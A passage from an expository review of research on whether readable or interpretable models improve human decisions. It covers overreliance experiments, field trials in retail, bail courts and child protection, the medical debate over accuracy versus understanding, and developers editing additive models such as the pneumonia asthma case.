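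With an accurate model, *p* is large and *a* has much more weight than *b*. Here the officers gain four correct decisions by rejecting fewer right outputs and lose three by accepting more wrong ones. A study that reported only accuracy would show a small benefit from visibility, but not that officers now catch one in twenty of the model's mistakes instead of four in twenty.

With the visible model, officers accept three more mistakes but make four fewer needless overrides, so the bank is worse off if an accepted mistake costs over a third more than a needless override. The bank should also ask why it has officers review the outputs, since they would make 80 correct decisions by accepting every output unread, more than they make by reviewing either version's outputs. If they are there to catch mistakes, they catch fewer with the visible model.

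For this reason, Schöffer et al. (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that researchers should distinguish between how people rely on a model and how good their decisions are. In the apartment experiments, researchers did so by analysing ordinary and unusual apartments separately. If they had only averaged over all twelve, two difficult cases would have had little influence on the result.

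### Rules, points and curves

A linear model with coefficients in dollars is only one type of readable model. Two studies suggest that the type matters, even among models people would consider equally readable.

In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared decisions made with a black box and with an interpretable model. They controlled for what people believed beforehand. This matters because a loan officer who already thinks that late payments lead to default will often agree with a model that penalises them, and that agreement would look like reliance. The researchers also worked out how much a rational person would rely on the model given the available information, so they could identify reliance beyond that level. They found that interpretable models can cause overreliance, and that the amount varied even between models the researchers would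 consider equally interpretable. They described transparency as currently counterproductive for getting people to rely on models appropriately.

For *What do we even know about interpretability?*, the same researchers presented one model in two forms. One was a score, and the other was a set of logical rules in disjunctive normal form, which means a list of alternatives that each combine one or more conditions. The invented points table for loans shows how a score and a set of rules can be equivalent. It gives 2 points for late payments, 1 for high debt payments and 1 for a new job, and subtracts 1 for savings. If the bank refuses everyone with at least 2 points, it could express the same policy as follows:

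- Refuse if the applicant has late payments and lacks the savings.
- Refuse if the applicant has late payments and high debt payments.
- Refuse if the applicant has late payments and a new job.
- Refuse if the applicant has high debt payments and a new job, and lacks the savings.

Both versions refuse exactly the same applicants. In the experiment, people relied more on the score than on the rules and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by giving it non-integer coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the rules. The score's effect may therefore come partly from how simple it looks. This raises a concern about scoring systems with whole-number points, and the criticism comes from within the field, since Ustun is one of the developers of RiskSLIM.

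Neither study seems to have led to a full-length paper yet, so they deserve less weight than the apartment experiments. However, they help address the objection that the apartment results might be specific to linear formulas. Overreliance also occurs with models that don't use dollar coefficients, and changing only the form can increase or reduce it.

The evidence on additive models is somewhat more favourable. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. A generalised additive model made predictions from six features, such as temperature and time of day, and was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. Half the participants saw the model's curves, and the other half were shown nothing about how it worked. All of them knew its average error and could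 earn a bonus for accurate predictions.

Some participants had to choose at the start whether to use the model. Of those who saw the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The average error in people's predictions was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the group with the curves had the lower error under all three sets of rules for using the model, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,289 people to detect such a small effect reliably. The results are compatible with either no benefit or a modest one.

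The test also gave the curves little chance to help. Participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and the curves described the model as a whole instead of the hour in question. The researchers did not measure whether participants paid attention to the curves. A loan officer who kept the curves on the desk might get more from them. On the other hand, Bohlen and colleagues looked at average error, so they could have missed a loss on unusual hours like the one with unusual apartments.

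### When an explanation is worth checking

Defenders of explanations can reply that people ignore an explanation when checking it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh three options, often without realising it: accepting the output, checking it with the help of the explanation, or doing the task themselves. Accepting the output is effortless but risks a mistake. People will check it if that takes much less effort than doing the task and a correct answer is worth enough to them.

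According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations took about as much effort as the task. If the task is to answer a question about a passage, for example, reading an explanation of the answer may be as tiring as reading the passage. They tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong:

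- In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance.
- Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more.
- People relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.
- People placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

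These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, which depends on how worthwhile it is to check. They may also help explain the apartment experiments, where participants received a flat payment regardless of accuracy and so had little reason to check anything. A loan officer whose bad loans affect their bonus or career has more reason to check.

But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can verify a proposed route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A readable model's answer can rarely be verified this way. The officer can confirm in seconds that an applicant's points add up to 2, but that doesn't show whether the applicant will default. In the apartment experiments, the sum for the three-bathroom apartment was also correct. The mistake came from what the formula ignored, which people could see only by looking at the apartment.

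Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found nearly the opposite of the maze result. Feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This may be because, as the title suggests, a person needs some idea of the right answer to see that a list of features supports the wrong one. The solution to a difficult maze is easy to check, but a difficult judgement about a person or a price is hard both to make and to check. Loan decisions are more like these judgements, so an explanation would help least with borderline applicants, where an officer most needs it.

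A readable model could still make checking much easier when the user knows something about one of its inputs. Suppose the points table shows that an applicant received 2 points for late payments, enough for a refusal, and the officer remembers that a fault in the bank's own system delayed those payments. The officer can see from the table that the refusal depends on those payments, which a risk score alone would not show. This is probably the best argument for showing officers the model. The apartment and bicycle experiments could hardly test it, since their participants had no private knowledge about the cases.

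### What pooled results add

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI systems together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. In one example, people working with an AI system were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the system alone.

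The apartment experiments fit this pattern. People with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its prices on ordinary apartments. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) says that it is still hard for a person and a system together to outperform both the person alone and the system alone. It adds that researchers who judge such teams only by accuracy may encourage unfair decisions.

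Explanations seem to add little to the benefit people get from AI advice. In a recent meta-analysis, people who received advice with an explanation made better decisions than people who received no advice (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the advice without an explanation (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so bias may account for part of this small advantage. The type of explanation by itself made no significant difference.

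These averages cover explained advice in general, so they don't settle whether readable models help. Readable models should have had an advantage, because visible coefficients, unlike a post-hoc explanation, cannot misrepresent the model. The few direct tests do not show an advantage in people's average accuracy, and in the apartment experiments and the work by Skirzynski and colleagues, seeing the model sometimes led people to rely on it less appropriately. A meta-analysis of average accuracy could not detect that harm, and in the invented loan example the visible model would appear as a small success.

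Most of the pooled evidence also comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. Interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. With results this mixed, the effect could well be different for another group of users.

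There is some evidence that experts do better. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which transparent algorithms helped experts to accept accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones. The apartment experiments did not show both effects. However, the 2025 paper counts both readable models and explained black boxes as transparent, so its summary does not establish that experts benefit from simple models in particular.

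An estate agent would probably notice, without a warning, that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual, whether the model was visible or hidden. Expertise could therefore remove the harm that visible coefficients did to laypeople without making the coefficients useful. An experiment with estate agents would need to include both versions of the model to show whether seeing the coefficients helps them or only does no harm.

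## What happens when professionals use simple models at work

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were new to the task and lost little by getting it wrong. Field trials with people who make such decisions for a living are rarer, and the models they compare often differ in several ways at once, but they come closer to showing what a loan officer would do with a points table.

### Stock for fashion shops

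Tapestry, the New York company behind the brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, employs allocators, who decide which products to send to each shop and how many. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment in which two models advised the allocators. Brown describes the models in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school:

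- The interpretable model was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks.
- The uninterpretable model used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of sales, and also took in promotions and holidays.

Allocators made half of their decisions with each model. When they perceived a lot of uncertainty, they accepted more of the uninterpretable model's recommendations and performed better with it. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing at a similar level, so better advice doesn't seem to explain the difference in the allocators' performance. According to Brown, when the models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue.

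To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the developers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". When the interpretable model made a surprising recommendation, allocators looked for the reason and made up a story connecting the sales figures to it. They then overruled the recommendation because they overestimated their understanding of the process.

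A moving average can invite this. In an invented example, a shop sells 2, 3 and 10 handbags over three weeks, which the model weights at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It forecasts 0.4 + 0.9 + 5 = 6.3 handbags for next week. An allocator can see that the 10 accounts for most of the forecast, decide that a coach party must have come in, and send three. The story might be true, but the allocator could invent one like it for almost any unusual week. A model that combines 16 weeks of sales with a calendar of promotions gives the allocator no single number to explain away.

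The other explanation is peer involvement, which has little to do with readability. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model, and the researchers think they took this as a sign that the model was sound. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and allocators' inability to examine the model's reasoning.

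Accepting more recommendations was right on average, because sales suffered when allocators overruled the interpretable model. Judging by the average is sensible for handbags, where each mistake costs little and there are thousands of decisions. It would be less adequate for a bank or a hospital, where a few accepted mistakes can outweigh many needless overrides. The published summaries report overall acceptance and performance, so they don't show whether allocators who could read the model also caught more of its worst recommendations. The allocators' deference helped because the uninterpretable model was good. They would probably have accepted a bad one too, at least for a while, if colleagues they respected had worked on it.

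The experiment is strong evidence that a readable model can do worse than a black box when professionals use it, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The two models differed in form, the data they used, how much history they covered and who had helped build them. Allocators might have accepted the moving average more often if peers had also tested it. The interviews make overconfident troubleshooting a plausible cause, but interviews with ten decision-makers from one company can't measure how much of the gap it caused. The result fits one finding from the apartment experiments, where people who could see a model's coefficients strayed slightly further from its prices.

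### A points-based score in court

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple model that American courts use soon after an arrest, when a judge decides on what terms to release someone before trial. It uses nine factors, covering criminal history and age but not race or gender, to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of a new violent crime. Its developers calculated the weights from past data and published the factors.

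A second step turns the scores into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, describes how local officials such as prosecutors, public defenders and the court agree on what to recommend for each combination of scores. The recommendations vary by place, although the scores work the same way everywhere.

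*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

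The judge could choose a signature bond, which releases people on a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which they must deposit before release. The early data covers 1,891 cases, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that a single judge decided them. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared that judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations:

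| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

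With the printout, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, a larger increase than chance would easily produce. The judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. The overall rate of cash bail stayed almost the same, but the judge set bail for a somewhat different group of people.

Whether these were better decisions is difficult to measure. A signature bond is a mistake if the person goes on to miss court or commit a crime. Cash bail is a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and nobody can observe that, because the person never got one. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two groups. Because the case number decided who got a printout, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of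 these people, the share who get unnecessary bail must fall by the same amount. Therefore

change in error rate = change in *A* − change in *B*

where *A* is the share of all cases in which the judge chose a signature bond and the person misbehaved, and *B* is the share in which the judge chose a signature bond and the person did not.

For example, in the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, *A* was 211 of 943 cases without the printout and *B* was 494. With it, *A* was 202 of 948 and *B* was 503. *A* fell by 1.07 percentage points and *B* rose by 0.67, so the error rate fell by about 1.7 points. The same calculation gives a rise in the error rate of 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 for violent crimes. One would expect differences this small and inconsistent from chance in fewer than 2,000 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and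 adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant change in the judge's errors for any of the three outcomes.

Following the PSA more closely would not have helped either. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that a court that applied them automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often. Whether that makes the PSA worse depends partly on how bad one considers unnecessary bail. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crimes, the evidence favours the judge even if an unnecessary bail order is considered only about a third as bad as a crime.

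Some of this harshness may come from the officials' table of recommendations rather than the points. A county could leave the scores unchanged and recommend cash bail less often.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's. But nobody had trained it on bail cases, so we can learn little from this result about what a black-box model built for the purpose could do.

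### Why different decisions did not change the outcome

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results, which cover all the cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It reports that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crimes, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was matched by an increase in bail of $500 or less.

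None of this changed later outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and the groups did not differ significantly in violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also supported some of the research, so its interests are unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

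Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also do little to prevent misbehaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that share holds for people with a score of 5, moving 13 in every 100 of them from a signature bond to bail would prevent fewer than one case of misbehaviour. If bail has so little effect, even a perfectly readable and accurate score could not have improved outcomes much by changing who receives it.

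The trial therefore tests the last links of the chain better than most research does. But because it compares cases with a score to cases without one, it shows only that this simple model did not help, not what its simplicity contributed. To learn that, a court would need a third group of cases in which judges received a score from an equally accurate black box, or the same PSA score with its factors hidden. The printout also included the person's criminal history, so having the record summarized may explain part of the modest change in decisions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses data from the trial to look for better scoring rules and aims to keep the PSA's transparency and interpretability. It assumes these qualities are worth keeping and does not test whether judges use them.

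A score can improve outcomes in other settings. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether teams of child-protection workers could consult an algorithm when they decided which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases, and the algorithm showed a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later go into foster care. Child injuries fell by 29%, and the agency also carried out less surveillance of Black children. The results likely differ from Dane County's partly because an investigation can protect a child directly, while bail seems to deter few people. Grimon and Mills found that workers looked more carefully at other information that the algorithm emphasised, so the benefit did not come only from following the score. But this trial too compared having an algorithm with not having one, so a model that workers could not read might have done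 as well.

### What clinicians want from a model

For decades, doctors have estimated risk by adding up points, so medicine is a natural place for simple models. Doctors want different things from a model depending on what they think it is for. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, cite interviews by Cai and colleagues about an AI system for pathologists, who examine tissue for disease. Some pathologists wanted the system to be as accurate as possible. Others expected it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves, and one of them said "it doesn't have to be very accurate".

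The second group can already check the output by looking at the tissue. A doctor who receives a prediction of kidney failure has no equivalent check. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) separates tasks where the model and the clinician are about equally accurate, such as a second reading of a mammogram, from tasks where the model is far more accurate because it combines more predictors than a person can. A disagreement over a mammogram is a reason to look again, but a clinician who disagrees with a kidney failure prediction can hardly tell whether the model has detected something real or made an error.

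Grote argues that opacity makes this worse, because a clinician who doesn't know which predictors a model uses can't tell whether they make medical sense or when to override the model. He cites studies in which faulty outputs misled clinicians, and others in which junior clinicians deferred to the model. He worries that such deference may keep juniors from becoming experts. But a model that takes time to read is harder to use on a busy ward, so Grote asks that evaluations of any remedy for opacity also consider time pressure and mental load.

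This is better evidence of what clinicians need than of whether simple models provide it. The pathologists were discussing image analysis, for which nobody has a usable points table. Faulty advice can mislead clinicians, so some safeguard is desirable, but the laboratory experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt that showing clinicians how a model works is enough.

### Accuracy or understanding

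The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should put accuracy first, because what matters to a patient is that a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. He says that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect some compensating benefit.

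Hatherley and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy does not treat anyone. Patients benefit only through what doctors do with the output, and doctors may ignore or misuse a model they don't understand. A less accurate model could then do more good. An invented example with yes-or-no outputs for 100 patients shows how, if rejecting an output means choosing the opposite answer:

| | Black box | Readable model |
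|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 90 | 85 |
| Right outputs that doctors accept | 75 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs that doctors reject | 4 of 10 | 6 of 15 |
| Correct decisions | 79 | 86 |

Doctors using the readable model make the correct decision for seven more patients, even though that model is right less often. The advantage comes entirely from the doctors' distrust of the black box. If they accepted its correct outputs as readily as the readable model's, they would accept about 85 of the 90 and make 89 correct decisions. London could fairly answer that the hospital should keep the more accurate model and work on the doctors' trust in it.

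So the argument depends on how doctors respond to each kind of model and whether a hospital can change that. Hatherley and colleagues rely on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when following it would give better results. They report that it is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque. The allocators at Tapestry instead rejected the model they could read, and peer involvement may have overcome their distrust of the other one. Doctors are at least as likely as allocators to trust their own understanding of a process over a three-line formula. They also more often know something important that is missing from the model, and then they would be right to overrule it.

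Hatherley and colleagues also argue, more practically, that even if the preference for readable models is a mere prejudice, designers have reason to cater to it when it is common enough to keep a better model out of use. That is a reasonable argument for adoption, but it supports anything clinicians like, whether or not it helps them judge a case. Hatherley and colleagues use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, so their conclusion is not specific to short rule lists or points tables.

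Grote makes a stronger objection to the comparison with drugs. A drug that works in a trial will probably work in the next hospital too, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital labels its data differently, treats different patients or uses another camera. He cites a study of models for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays, which found that many relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Validation is therefore a weaker guarantee for a model than for a drug, and a hospital that can see which predictors a model uses has another way to find such faults.

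But readable models can also fail when they are used in a new place. Grote says that such changes threaten any statistical model, though he considers deep networks particularly vulnerable. The PSA's factors were public, but it still took outcome data to reveal its weak performance in Dane County. Grote's defence is also conditional, because he doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of clinical medicine. He prefers deep networks with some interpretable components, such as one that compares a mammogram with earlier cases. The experiments with bird photographs showed that people can find components like these hard to use.

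The two sides are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London would accept a less accurate model given concrete assurance that it benefits patients in other ways, and Hatherley and colleagues don't want hospitals to reject black boxes altogether. They disagree about which model to choose when nobody has compared the effects on patients. The readable model is a defensible choice when it is only slightly less accurate and doctors have relevant knowledge of their own. As the accuracy gap grows, doctors would have to make up for errors on more patients by using the readable model better than they would use a black box. A hospital should want trial evidence before it assumes that they will.

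### Explanations for fraud analysts

An organisation that doesn't want to replace its black box can give staff post-hoc explanations instead. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two tests of this by their research group. In the first, analysts who review online purchases for fraud judged real past transactions for which the researchers knew the right answer. The analysts always saw the model's score, and in some conditions they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, another widely used method. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

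This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant by application-grounded evaluation, and it shows why such tests are rare. The analysts had to take time from their regular work, which caused the researchers many logistical problems.

The second test concerned peer review, where conference organisers match each submitted paper to a suitable reviewer. A model narrows down the candidates, and a person under time pressure picks one. Chen and Talwalkar's group tested a simplified version with stand-in participants, who matched a short summary to one of several articles. For some participants, an explanation method highlighted words in the articles. Most of them thought the highlights helped, and they felt more confident, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, only a mention of rising river levels distinguished the right article from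 the others, and the explanation method SHAP did not visibly highlight it.

The matching result is weaker evidence about professionals than the fraud result because its participants were stand-ins. Both tests used post-hoc explanations added to an unchanged black box, so neither is evidence against models that are simple from the start. But they weaken the idea that experience alone makes explanations useful, since the fraud analysts had plenty of experience.

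### Workload, incentives and rules

How staff use a model depends on more than its form. At the fashion retailer Zara, a system recommended prices to managers during sales campaigns. IESE Business School reports that most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check, relying on their own judgement instead. Similarly, if a bank's officers override a points table, the cause may be their workload rather than the table.

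Zara then changed its dashboards to show managers the revenue they had earned in a form that was easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. For someone who needs to know whether their overrides help, seeing the results of their decisions may be more useful than seeing how the model works. Allocators might also have done less troubleshooting if they had seen what each override cost in lost sales.

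The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment with the sales staff of a multinational drug company. The researchers varied the work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives around an AI system. Sales performance improved when these suited the way each person preferred to think, but could fall below the baseline when they did not. Because the researchers changed all four together, it is unclear which mattered most, but the experiment shows that the conditions around a system can determine whether it helps.

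Workplace rules affect how much a model can influence decisions. Judges in Dane County were free to ignore the PSA, and the law required them to weigh other factors, such as ties to the community. If the county had required a written reason for every departure from the PSA, judges would probably have agreed with it more often without understanding the score any better. Similarly, a bank that introduced its points table along with a new bonus scheme and a rule that managers must approve every override would struggle to separate the table's effect from the effects of the other changes. It could isolate the table's effect by keeping the bonus and the rule the same for all officers and choosing at random who sees the points as well as the score.

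## How developers use readable models to find and fix errors

Developers and auditors inspect a model before other people rely on it. They can spend days checking it, while a loan officer has a queue of applications, and they can go back to the data and change the model. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's coefficients made laypeople worse at correcting an odd price, but the researchers had used the same coefficients to work out which apartments the model would misprice. The best-known argument for readable models also comes from developers' work on models that predict deaths from pneumonia.

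### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers still decided the networks were too dangerous to use, because a readable rule-based method had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

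Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule reflected a real pattern. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The records therefore show the risk for people with asthma who get intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know their risk if it sends them home.

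In an invented example, 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, 8% die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. Nearly all the asthma patients received intensive care, so an accurate model predicts a risk of about 8% for them, which is below average. If a hospital used the model to choose whom to send home, the asthma patients it sent home would face a 20% risk of death instead of 8%. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because those patients received the same care.

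The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could see and change the weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. The model had a graph for each of 46 features and ten more for pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than those of the two black-box models they compared it with (0.846 and 0.849).

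Each graph shows how much a feature adds to a patient's risk score or subtracts from it. The asthma graph has only two levels, and the level for patients with asthma is the lower one. A developer who notices this can delete the asthma effect or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the score. The model converts the total score into a probability with the same formula as the points table for loans, so it is easy to calculate what an edit does. Suppose a patient's total is −2.0, of which asthma contributes −0.3:

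| Edit | Asthma's contribution | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Delete the effect | 0 | −1.7 | 15% |
| Redraw the graph | +0.3 | −1.4 | 20% |

The graph doesn't show which edit is right. Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma have a much higher risk if they aren't hospitalized, so deleting the effect probably still leaves their predicted risk too low. But the records include few such people, so the developer has to get the right number from medical knowledge or other data. Deleting one graph may also leave similar errors elsewhere in the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

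Some graphs revealed how the hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes most healthy adults. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients in that range. The records listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

This is good evidence that experts can find serious faults by reading a model, but the asthma pattern is a weak test because the researchers already knew to look for it. The graphs for lung disease and chest pain are more convincing because the 1990s project had missed those patterns, although they were still only suspected faults. Developers can also find such patterns when the model itself isn't readable. Bastani and colleagues used a surrogate tree to find a similar one in a model of diabetes risk. Readable models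 have a clearer advantage for repairs, because editing a surrogate doesn't change the black box.

The method becomes harder to apply as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best black box, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. A developer who works this way could easily miss a dangerous pattern that affects other patients.

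### Tools for editing curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), by Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models without writing code. Users select part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect, or make it rise or fall steadily. The program recalculates the model's accuracy, shows which groups of people the edit affects, and keeps a history so users can undo changes.

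The researchers and a physician used it on the pneumonia data. They deleted the asthma effect and smoothed an abrupt rise in risk around age 86. They also edited the curve for people over 100, whose predicted risk suddenly fell to the level of people about 30 years younger. The drop might have reflected unusually healthy survivors or the small number of patients. Physicians feared that it would deprive very old people of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Of the 28 patients affected, two who had survived were now wrongly classed as likely to die, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004 in a sample of 5,000.

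Accuracy on old records can't show whether such an edit improves the model, because those records reflect the same unequal care as the training data. A correct repair of the asthma graph should therefore slightly lower the model's accuracy on them. Wang and colleagues accept this and call for testing edited models in their intended use.

In their second medical example, a physician had used data on 26,564 children at a large hospital to train an additive model that predicted which children should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's temperature curve had a peak near 96°F and several dips at high fevers, none of which made physiological sense. The physician smoothed them out, worried that a child whose temperature fell in a dip might go untreated and die.

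That is a sensible precaution, but the model learned from which children received sepsis treatment, so its curves partly reflect doctors' past decisions. The team suspected that one dip came from doctors waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. A smoother curve is easier to defend medically, but it may not identify more children with sepsis. The team also preferred false alarms to missed cases, and said they would have edited the model differently for a disease where false alarms do more harm. They planned to follow the edited model in a large hospital, but the paper includes no results from its use there.

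Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On one curve, applicants whose debts were close to 0% of income had a lower predicted chance of repaying than those with debts of 3% to 8%. The task list suggested raising the score for low debt. Five of the seven thought the original pattern made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them raised the score anyway. One said the model should not penalize people for having no debt, and the other wanted the score to change steadily with debt and expected other features to capture inexperience. A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

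An edit can correct an error, express a value or make a model easier to explain, and the new curve doesn't show which of these was the reason. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". All seven participants gave the program the highest rating for enjoyment, but the researchers had recruited them from a discussion board for software that fits additive models, so they were probably enthusiasts. Only one participant reported better predictions in real use, recalling that smoothing curves had made models at work more accurate.

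### People who correct their own classifiers

Some of the first evidence that explanations help people repair models came from people with no technical training. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues recruited 13 students from outside computer science. Algorithms had sorted 122 emails from one employee of the energy company Enron into four folders, and the students saw printed explanations based on rules, keywords or similar emails. They spent 15 minutes on each type and wrote corrections on the printouts in any way they liked.

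In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues reported that people gave generous feedback, some of which looked promising for learning algorithms. In two further experiments for a 2009 paper, they built some of the students' advice into the algorithms and concluded that this was feasible. But later researchers cite the same paper to warn that users' corrections can also make predictions worse.

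That warning comes from Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, who ran a larger test with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Participants had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. It used naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies the evidence from each word:

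odds of hockey = (hockey messages / baseball messages) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

Each *r* is how many times as likely a word is in hockey messages as in baseball messages. For example, suppose the hockey folder has twice as many messages as the baseball folder, "ice" is four times as likely in hockey messages, and "pitch" is half as likely. The odds that a message containing both words is about hockey are then 2 × 4 × ½ = 4, or an 80% probability.

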